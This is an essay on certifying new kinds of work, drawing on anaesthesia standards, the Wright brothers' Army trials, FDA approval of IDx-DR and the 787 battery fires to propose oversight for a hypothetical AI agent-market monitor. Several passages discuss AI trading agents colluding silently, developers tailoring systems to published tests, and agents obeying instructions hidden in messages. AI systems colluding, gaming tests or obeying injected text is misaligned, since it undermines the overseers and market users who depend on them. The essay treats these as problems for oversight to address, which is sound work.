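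Certifying a practitioner means predicting how they will do work that the examiner won't see. In the United States, for example, aircraft mechanics take federal exams after an approved course or enough supervised experience, and work under a certified mechanic until they pass. Checking the work itself requires no such prediction, but someone has to check each piece.

Suppose 10% of the programs that uncertified programmers write have a serious fault, compared with 2% for certified programmers, and that testing catches 90% of faults. If a company hires uncertified programmers and tests everything, 1% of its programs will still have a serious fault. If it hires only certified programmers and tests nothing, 2% will. Doing both would reduce this to 0.2%, provided that testing catches the same share of faults for both groups. It may not, since the faults that good programmers leave are often harder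 to find.

A program can pass every test and still fail at its purpose, as the vanishing database illustrated. Where such a failure could kill someone, as in aircraft and medical devices, regulators examine both the finished system and the process that produced it.

### Anaesthesia and an insurer's files

An anaesthetist can't test an anaesthetic on a patient in advance the way a programmer tests code, and a mistake can cause brain damage within minutes. Surgeons had used ether since 1846. By the 1980s, American anaesthetists had long had formal training, medical licences and specialist exams, but they didn't have detailed rules for monitoring patients during an operation.

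An insurer's costs prompted the change. Anaesthetists made up about 3% of the doctors whom Harvard's malpractice insurer covered, but their cases accounted for about 12% of its payouts. A committee led by the anaesthetist John Eichhorn studied the accidents. In the most common kind, the patient was not getting enough air and nobody noticed in time.

The Harvard hospitals adopted the committee's standards in 1985 and published them in 1986. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout the operation, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and monitor breathing and circulation continuously. A colleague could check compliance with these rules without having to judge the anaesthetist's skill. In October 1986 the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar standards for the whole country.

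The society had also begun a much larger study of closed malpractice claims, those that insurers had finished with. Anaesthetists read the insurers' files and judged what had gone wrong. In a 1989 analysis of 1,097 claims, they concluded that better monitoring could have prevented the injury in just under a third. For 93% of these, they thought two devices would have been enough: a pulse oximeter, which is a clip that estimates the oxygen in the blood by shining light through a finger, and a device that measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath.

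Claims files can show how accidents happen but not how often, because they leave out every operation that went well. Knowing the outcome also affects how reviewers judge the care. In a 1991 experiment, 112 anaesthetists judged cases in which researchers had changed only how badly the patient was hurt. When the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, the share who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. Reviewers of an AI system's failures will probably make the same mistake, and could partly avoid it by judging the record before they learn the outcome.

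### Counting accidents before and after

Eichhorn later counted the serious accidents that anaesthesia alone had caused among relatively healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals:

| Period | Anaesthetics | Serious accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 to mid-1985, before the standards | 757,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Mid-1985 to mid-1988, after the standards | 244,000 | 1 | 0 |

The accident rate fell from 1 in 75,700 to 1 in 244,000. This is weaker evidence than it looks. If the standards had made no difference, each of the 11 accidents would have had a 24.4% chance of falling in the later period, because that period had 24.4% of the anaesthetics. The chance that at most one of them fell there is

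0.756¹¹ + 11 × 0.244 × 0.756¹⁰ ≈ 0.21,

or about one in five. Anaesthetists were also getting better equipment and paying more attention to safety in those years, so the standards may not deserve all the credit even if the improvement was real.

A randomised trial avoids this problem. In 1993 Jakob Møller and colleagues in Denmark published a trial in which they randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to be monitored with or without a pulse oximeter. Staff found low blood oxygen in 7.9% of the patients with oximeters and 0.4% of those without. But the two groups showed no statistically significant difference in complications after surgery (about 10% with oximeters and 9.4% without) or deaths in hospital (1.1% and 1.0%).

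The trial was large by most standards but far too small to settle whether oximeters prevent deaths from anaesthesia. Suppose anaesthesia kills one patient in 10,000 and oximeters halve that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about

7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² = 470,000

patients in each group, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two death rates. Møller and colleagues had a little over 10,000 in each. A tornado forecaster gets a result every day, but no single hospital could collect enough anaesthetic deaths to judge a safety device.

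Anaesthetists sensibly kept the oximeter because low oxygen is dangerous, the device detects it, and it costs little compared with an operation. In the Danish study, 80% of the anaesthetists said they felt more secure when they used one. Such consensus is evidence that a rule is practical and that experienced people believe in it, but not that patients do better. It may still be reason enough to adopt the rule when the precaution is cheap and the possible harm is grave. A hospital that met the standard could say that it took the accepted precautions, but not that it had proved its anaesthetics were safer.

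Adopting a standard by consensus can also make it harder to test whether the standard works. The American Society of Anesthesiologists required pulse oximetry from 1990, and after that few American doctors could have justified leaving half of their patients without it in a trial. An overseer who plans to require a check for every AI system should therefore run a trial of it first, while it is still acceptable to leave some systems unchecked.

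### Four attempts at a standard

The two occupations produced four quite different standards:

| | Aptitude tests | Certificate in Data Processing | Software engineering licence exam | Harvard monitoring standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggered it | Shortage of programmers | Doubts about who was qualified | Fear of dangerous software | Cost of malpractice claims |
| Who wrote it | IBM and other employers | An association of data-processing staff | Licensing boards and engineering societies | Anaesthetists, using an insurer's claims |
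| What it measured | Skill at puzzles | Knowledge and experience | Engineering knowledge | Whether someone was watching the patient |
| Years after the work began | About 7 | About 17 | About 68 | About 139 |
| Shown to work? | No | No | No, too few candidates | Not conclusively |

Only the monitoring standards became part of everyday work. They covered every operation, whoever was in charge, and were based on a record of specific accidents. Everyone already agreed that a healthy patient should not suffocate during an operation, so the standards didn't require agreement on what makes an excellent anaesthetist. The programmers' exams depended on a picture of the ideal programmer, but universities and businesses never agreed on one.

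Two occupations are too few to support a general law, and hospitals have more power to enforce rules on their staff than any association has over programmers. Still, the comparison suggests that the overseer of an originated task might begin with rules that make a few clearly unwanted outcomes less likely. In market monitoring, people could probably agree that nobody wants a crash that wipes out pension savings, even if they can't say what excellent monitoring looks like.

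### What a new occupation had that AI lacks

The anaesthetists who read the claims had given thousands of anaesthetics. When a chart showed a falling heart rate and no response, they knew what a colleague should have seen. Someone who reads the agent-market monitor's records has never done its job, so they can't fill in the gaps from experience. Other AI systems could read the records, but they may have learned the same mistakes.

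Harvard's standards also depended on liability. Patients or their families knew that something had gone wrong, they could name the doctor, and the insurer had to pay. If trading agents overcharge a million customers by 10p each, the customers lose £100,000 in total, but probably none of them complains. An AI also can't lose its licence or its savings, so nobody has a reason to keep a record of its failures unless someone else is liable for them.

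Human occupations change slowly enough for institutions to keep up. About 17 years passed between the first programmers and the first certificate for them. A developer that replaces its model every six months would go through about 34 models in that time. One model's certificate or track record is weak evidence about the next model. Rules about the work itself should last longer, just as Harvard's rule about checking blood pressure every five minutes applied to each new doctor.

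New occupations also begin small, so early mistakes harm relatively few people. The Harvard hospitals took nine and a half years to give the 757,000 anaesthetics in Eichhorn's first period. An AI system that handles 100,000 cases a day would pass that number on its eighth day. If one anaesthetist in 1,000 has a dangerous habit, about one patient in 1,000 is exposed to it. But copies of an AI model share their habits, so a dangerous one would be present in every case at once, before anyone knew that a standard was needed.

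### What AI makes easier

In some ways an AI system is much easier to study than a profession. A developer can keep a complete log of what the system received and did, including the cases that went well, so an overseer can calculate a failure rate, which the claims reviewers could not do. If the overseer finds a fault and the developer can correct it, every copy can have the correction within a day, whereas doctors may take years to change a habit.

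Trials can also be much smaller. Møller and colleagues could treat each patient only once, with or without an oximeter. An overseer can often run the same recorded case through an AI system twice, with and without a safety check, and look only at the cases where the results differ. Suppose the system fails once in 10,000 cases, and the check prevents half of those failures and causes no new ones. The two runs would then differ once in 20,000 cases. If the check had no effect, the chance that six differences would all favour it is 1 in 64. To have an 80% chance of seeing at least six differences, the overseer would need about 160,000 cases, each run twice. Under the same assumptions, the hospital trial would need about 940,000 patients.

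Replaying a case is less reliable for the agent-market monitor, because a recording can't show how the trading agents would have reacted to a halt. The overseer could use a simulated market, but would have to show that its agents react like real ones.

Anaesthetists found a way to learn from failures without waiting for many patients to die. In the 1970s Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, and his colleagues interviewed anaesthetists about mistakes and equipment faults that had hurt a patient or could have. In 1978 they reported on 359 such incidents and attributed 82% of them to human error, such as turning the wrong knob on a gas machine. The overseer could also collect near misses by asking traders, customers and the agents' owners to report any episode that worried them, even if nobody lost money. With complete logs and thousands of episodes a month, the overseer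 might gather as many reports in weeks as Cooper did in years. The reports would still leave out silent collusion unless somebody noticed its effect on prices.

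## Certifying a system that has no predecessor

Someone has to decide whether to let the agent-market monitor run before it has produced any near misses to report. Authorities have faced similar decisions about an aeroplane when hardly anyone had flown, a diagnostic program that works without a doctor, and a battery that the safety rules did not cover. None of these had a predecessor, but people already knew what they wanted it to do, or at least what they wanted it not to do. For an originated task, people may not know even that, which limits how far the authorities' methods apply.

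### A price for each mile per hour

In December 1907 the US Army Signal Corps invited bids for a flying machine. *Signal Corps Specification, No. 486* left the size, shape and materials to the maker and concentrated on what the machine had to do. It had to carry two people weighing about 350 pounds together, stay in the air for an hour under full control, and land fit to take off again at once. The target speed was 40 miles per hour. The Army would pay 10% less for each mile per hour below that and 10% more for each one above, up to 44, and would reject any machine slower than 36. The maker had three attempts at each test and got no money until the machine passed.

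The Army based its terms partly on what the likely sellers, Orville and Wilbur Wright, had told an officer they could provide. This account comes from *Signal Corps Specification No. 486*, an annotated copy of the document on a website about the brothers. At that point the Wrights had never carried a passenger, flown faster than 35 miles per hour or taught anyone else to fly. Taking their advice was safe enough because the Army paid only for results.

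The first trials ended in a crash in September 1908, after a propeller cracked and fouled a rudder wire (Bradsher, 2019, *The United States Army Buys Its First Aeroplane, 1909*). The crash killed the passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, and put Orville in hospital for seven weeks. The Army postponed the trials, and in July 1909 Orville flew with a passenger for an hour and 12 minutes. Three days later he flew five miles to a hill near Alexandria, Virginia, at 37.735 miles per hour, and back at 47.431.

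Flying in both directions removes the effect of a steady wind along the course. If the machine flies at speed *v* in still air and the wind blows at speed *w*, the two ground speeds are *v* − *w* and *v* + *w*, which average *v*. The official speed was this average, 42.583 miles per hour, and the Wrights received $25,000 plus a $5,000 bonus.

The Wrights had also prepared carefully for the test. Lieutenant Benjamin Foulois, the passenger on the speed trial, later wrote that they chose him because he was short and light and could read a map. Near the finish, Orville pointed the nose down to gain speed. These choices did no harm, but they show how makers tailor their work to a published test, and AI developers have the same incentive.

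The tests measured what the machine could do but gave little evidence of how often it would crash. A machine that crashed on average once every ten flying hours would have completed a one-hour flight about 90% of the time. The Army could accept that risk because it was buying a single aeroplane for a few volunteers.

An overseer could buy the agent-market monitor on similar terms, at a price that rises with the number of planted collusion cases it catches. The contract would need a separate limit on false alarms, since a monitor that flags everything would catch every planted case. The contract would also cover only the kinds of harm that someone had thought to plant.

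### Approval without a similar product

In the United States, many makers get a medical device to market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, which the agency calls the predicate. A device with no predicate automatically goes into class III, the highest-risk class, and its maker normally has to go through a much fuller approval process.

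FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* describes another route, in which the maker proposes controls on the new type of device, such as particular tests or warnings. The agency grants the request if the evidence shows that these controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. It then writes a regulation for the new type, and the device can serve as the predicate for later devices of that type.

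In 2018 the FDA used this route to authorise IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to diagnose a disease without a clinician checking the result. The system tests for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software determines whether the patient needs to see a specialist.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. The developers could not change the software once the trial began. The operators had never photographed an eye before and got four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, better pictures of the same eyes, and expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's results. The researchers had discussed the pass marks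 with the FDA in advance:

| | Pass mark | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The system passed, but the confidence interval for its sensitivity extends below the 85% pass mark, so the true figure could be below that mark. The reading centre had no complete grade for 40 participants. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory collection of images. The clinical figure is more useful to a patient because it comes from ordinary clinics, where beginners took the images, and was measured against a more demanding reference standard.

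The FDA permitted only narrow use of the system. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the agency's decision summary, which restricts the system to one model of camera and to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The summary includes a warning that the system does not screen for glaucoma or any other disease. The maker also had to specify in advance how large a software change would require a new submission.

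The regulation that came out of this decision requires later makers to measure sensitivity and specificity under realistic conditions, report confidence intervals, and test how much the results vary with the operator and the camera (eCFR, *Title 21*). It sets no minimum sensitivity. In August 2020 the agency found a second company's detector substantially equivalent (FDA, *EyeArt*). *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of another detector, again with expert readers as the reference.

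Approving detectors for their similarity to earlier ones can let quality decline gradually. If each detector could be two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, the fifth successor could be ten points less sensitive than the original. Comparing every detector with expert readers reveals such a decline.

Those readers were available because IDx-DR was a new kind of device for a task that people already did. The agent-market monitor has no equivalent of a reading centre. If a regulator approved a first monitor that could not detect silent collusion, later monitors might win approval by resembling it, and nobody would have a reference that revealed the flaw they shared.

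### Made-to-order rules for a new battery

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has general safety rules for airliners. If a design has a feature that the agency did not foresee when it wrote these rules, it issues "special conditions" for that model. In 2004 Boeing told the FAA that its new 787 would use large rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. The existing battery rules dated from 1965, with additions in 1977 and 1978 after a series of fires and failures in nickel-cadmium batteries. Lithium-ion batteries overheat more easily than nickel-cadmium ones, and some contain a flammable liquid.

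The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) lists nine requirements for the new batteries. The second requires the design to rule out any self-sustaining, uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure, which engineers call thermal runaway. The pilots' union, which sent in the only comments, wanted the conditions to guarantee that crews could put out a battery fire. The FAA replied that its requirements were intended to prevent such fires and left the conditions unchanged.

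Boeing then had to show that the battery met the conditions. Its safety assessment concluded that only overcharging could make a battery cell catch fire, so Boeing required protections that would make overcharging rarer than once in a billion flight hours. Boeing recognised that a short circuit inside a cell could make the cell vent, or release its contents under pressure, but expected no fire. It estimated that venting would happen about once in 10 million flight hours. The FAA certified the aircraft in August 2011.

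On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston, and a mechanic traced it to a burning battery. Nine days later, another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after a battery of the same model vented, and the FAA grounded the American fleet. By then, the 787s in service had flown fewer than 52,000 hours in total. At Boeing's predicted rate, the expected number of ventings in that many hours was 0.0052, and the chance of two or more was about 1 in 74,000.

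### What the investigators found

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, traced the Boston fire to a short circuit in one cell, which overheated and set off the other seven. NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) identifies several weaknesses in the evidence behind the approval:

- The battery's maker, GS Yuasa, had not tested it under the most severe conditions it could meet in service, and the battery it did test differed from the final design.
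- Boeing's analysis did not consider that a short circuit in one cell could spread overheating to the others.
- Boeing set the highest operating temperature at 158°F, the same as for the nickel-cadmium batteries in its other aircraft. Tests after the fire showed that the lithium-ion cells began to heat themselves at 144°F.
- Neither Boeing nor the FAA had audited GS Yuasa. Boeing relied on its contractor Thales, whose two audits found 11 discrepancies, none of them directly about how GS Yuasa made the cells.

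The Japan Transport Safety Board also found that the safety assessment had left out the internal short-circuit test because a short circuit in an experiment during development had not led to thermal runaway. But the overheating had not spread in that experiment because the box, unlike the one in the aircraft, had no ground wire.

FlightGlobal reports that the NTSB blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA for not noticing the omission. The FAA's criterion was sound, since its second condition ruled out what happened. The failure was in verifying that the battery met that condition. Flying could not show this in practice, because by the 3/*n* rule it would take about 30 million flight hours without a venting to show that the rate was below one per 10 million hours.

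The prediction therefore had to come from analysis, which is only as good as its list of possible failures. The fleet went on to experience venting once every 26,000 hours. If the engineers had allowed a 1% chance that they had overlooked a fault that frequent, the expected rate would have risen to about one in 2 million hours, nearly five times the stated figure. The ten papers on scheming that shared one assumption had the same weakness.

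Boeing's repair depended less on a correct prediction. The company changed the battery to make overheating less likely to spread, and added a steel enclosure, which the special conditions had not required, with a duct that carries smoke out of the aircraft. The overseer of the agent-market monitor could similarly limit the damage a wrong alarm can do, however rare the developer expects wrong alarms to be.

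The investigation also improved the criteria for later batteries. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB called for a test that shows how a battery behaves when a cell short-circuits internally. The FAA still writes special conditions for lithium batteries aircraft by aircraft, as in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Special Conditions* for modified Boeing 757s. These conditions suit the design they were written for, but years of writing them do not necessarily produce a general rule.

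### The safety case

When a regulator issues special conditions, it writes the requirements and the maker shows that it has met them. With a safety case, the operator has to explain why the whole system is safe enough for a stated use, and the regulator decides whether the argument is sound.

British regulators came to rely on this method after industrial accidents. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 killed 28 people, and from 1984 operators of the most hazardous plants had to submit a written account of the dangers and their precautions. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha killed 167 people. Workers had removed a pump's safety valve for maintenance, and the next shift started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. A government inspector had visited the platform weeks earlier. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended requiring every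 offshore operator to produce a safety case, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992.

A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. For the agent-market monitor, the main claim might be that letting it pause trading will not cause a serious loss. The operator could support this with three smaller claims:

1. The monitor can pause at most ten agents for ten minutes. Testers tried to get past this limit and failed.
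2. Pauses of that size do little damage. In 500 trial pauses, no trader lost more than £1,000.
3. A person can cancel a pause within a minute. The exchange's staff managed this in every drill.

A critic might notice that all 500 trial pauses took place in calm markets, so the second claim doesn't cover a panic. The critic can find that gap because the operator had to write down the evidence for each claim. In Boeing's case, a reader could have asked what supported the assumption that a short circuit would not spread to other cells.

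A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who wrote it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork. A new AI system has no such record, but its developer may be just as sure that it is safe before work on the safety case begins. A regulator could guard against that by paying a second team to argue that the system is unsafe.

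### What AI certificates and audits check

By late 2026, companies and governments had begun to set up similar checks for AI. Most of these assess whether a system is likely to do harm or whether its developer follows suitable procedures, not how well the system does work that has no human precedent.

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also insures agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Auditors examine the policies of the company seeking certification, while testers try to make its agent leak data, produce harmful content or misuse the software it controls. A certificate lasts a year, and testers return every quarter. In October 2026 the start-up partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, whose SOC 2 reports many software firms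 already use to show customers that they protect data. Accountants are used to checking whether a company has a control and follows it, which is a different skill from judging what an agent produces.

The reliability tests in AIUC-1 come closest to measuring quality, since they check for invented facts. A tester can check a customer service agent's answers against the company's refund policy. With the agent-market monitor, a tester could confirm that the messages quoted in an alarm exist, but could not look up whether the trading was harmful.

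Certificates for products on sale do not cover models that a developer uses only internally. In October 2026, METR proposed a way to assess these unreleased models. They matter here because a company may use a new model for its own research months before outsiders can try it. An assessment could show that this use is safe enough without showing that the research is any good.

The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois's new law is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Similar laws in California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework, which sets out how they manage serious risks. An auditor can compare a company's conduct with such a framework, much as Thales compared GS Yuasa's conduct with agreed procedures.

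The European Union's AI Act relies on harmonised standards, technical documents that translate the law's broad requirements into specific ones. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The European Commission requested the standards in 2023, but the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline. A draft on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025, and the bodies aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Because the standards were late, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest.

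The Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate, and their makers must state how accurate they are. This requirement depends on someone being able to measure accuracy. Most of the high-risk uses the Act lists are work that people did first, such as choosing between job applicants and assessing who should get credit.

Applied to the agent-market monitor, these checks would divide as follows:

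| Check | Safety and process | Quality of the monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Does it leak traders' data or obey instructions hidden in their messages? | Tests for invented facts, but not for missed harm |
| METR's proposal | Can its developer safely use an unreleased version in-house? | Not covered |
| Illinois audits | Does a large developer follow its own safety commitments? | Not covered |
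| EU standards | Does the maker manage risks and keep records, and can a person intervene? | Accuracy, once somebody has defined a correct alarm |

The first column is worth having because a monitor that leaks traders' plans does harm even if it detects collusion well. But a buyer who sees the word "certified" may assume that the certificate also covers quality. Readers could make the same mistake about a mathematics paper that "comes with Lean code".

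### A provisional certificate for the agent-market monitor

A regulator could still certify a small part of the monitor's job for a short time. The part to start with is the one most like inherited work, such as finding messages in which agents agree to fix prices. A first certificate might contain these terms:

| Term | Content |
|---|---|
| Stated use | Finding agreements to fix prices in the messages of up to 5,000 agents in one named market, and alerting a human supervisor |
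| Evidence | The monitor caught all 59 agreements that an outside team had planted. People read 300 episodes it had not flagged and found no agreements. |
| Limits | No claim about high prices without messages, or about market crashes. The monitor can pause at most ten agents, for ten minutes. |
| Expiry | After six months, or as soon as the developer changes the model or the market exceeds 5,000 agents |
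| Duty to report | The operator reports missed agreements and wrongful pauses within three days, and near misses every month. |
| Withdrawal | The monitor misses four or more of 20 new planted agreements in a month, or the operator alters the logs or fails to report. |

The regulator would choose 59 planted cases because a monitor that catches only 95% of such cases has less than a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). Catching all 59 would support a claim only about agreements that resemble the planted ones, so the outside team should invent new kinds each month, and the developer should not see them in advance.

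The rule for withdrawal has to allow for bad luck. A monitor that still catches 95% of agreements would miss four or more out of 20 in 1.6% of months, so the regulator would suspend a good monitor about once every five years. If the monitor's sensitivity fell to 70%, the test would have an 89% chance of detecting the drop in any given month.

Withdrawal also has to be realistic. The FAA could ground the 787 because airlines had other aircraft. If a market comes to depend on one monitor, a regulator may hesitate to switch it off even when there is strong evidence against it. The operator should therefore have to show in advance that it can run the market without the monitor, perhaps with fewer agents or slower trading, and should practise doing so.

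The regulator could extend the certificate to more uses as people agree on more of what counts as harm. If the regulator decides that silent collusion counts, it could add detecting collusion as a second stated use, with its own planted cases. Until then, the certificate should state on its first page that the monitor may miss silent collusion, as the label for IDx-DR warns that the system does not screen for glaucoma.

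### Frozen standards

One objection to certifying so early is that the first standard can preserve poor practice. Companies that have paid to comply will want to keep it, and customers will ask for it by name. A developer with a better method would then also have to pass an outdated test. Boeing's temperature limit shows how a number can remain in use after the technology it suited has been replaced. Programmers might have had a similar problem if their first certificate had become a compulsory licence in the 1960s.

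How serious this is depends on what the standard fixes. The Army's specification set requirements for speed and endurance but left the design open, so it did not tie later makers to the Wrights' machine. By 1911 the Army considered that machine obsolete and gave it to the Smithsonian Institution. Software can also keep improving after approval. *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging*, a 2026 FDA order, creates a class of imaging software with a "predetermined change control plan", in which the maker sets out certain changes beforehand.

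A test can also keep practice from changing if developers keep building for the same planted cases. The expiry date reduces this risk by requiring the regulator to review the test. A duty to keep complete logs and report failures carries little of this risk, because it would remain useful even if people changed their minds about what good monitoring is. A regulator can therefore safely adopt rules like this first.

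### Insurers and auditors with interests of their own

Another objection is that the people who do the checking may have conflicts of interest. The company under audit often chooses and pays the auditor, who hopes to be rehired the next year. An insurer that also writes the standard can earn more if more agents qualify for its policies. It also has little reason to look for losses that nobody will claim for, such as 10p lost by each of a million customers.

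An insurer's financial interest can also make certification more careful. Harvard's malpractice insurer had to pay for anaesthetic accidents, which gave it a reason to find out how they happened. An insurer that approves careless agents will lose money if it also has to pay for the harm they do. A regulator could strengthen that incentive by requiring the insurer to bear a substantial share of every loss. It could also make the operator pay into a compensation fund for losses too small for anyone to claim.

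There is experimental evidence that changing who pays auditors makes their reports more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different system at a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. Auditors at these factories were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

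A regulator could appoint and pay AI auditors in the same way. In Gujarat, inspectors could check an auditor's honesty by measuring the smoke again. For the agent-market monitor, inspectors could recheck the logs and rerun the planted cases, but they could not yet check a verdict on silent collusion.
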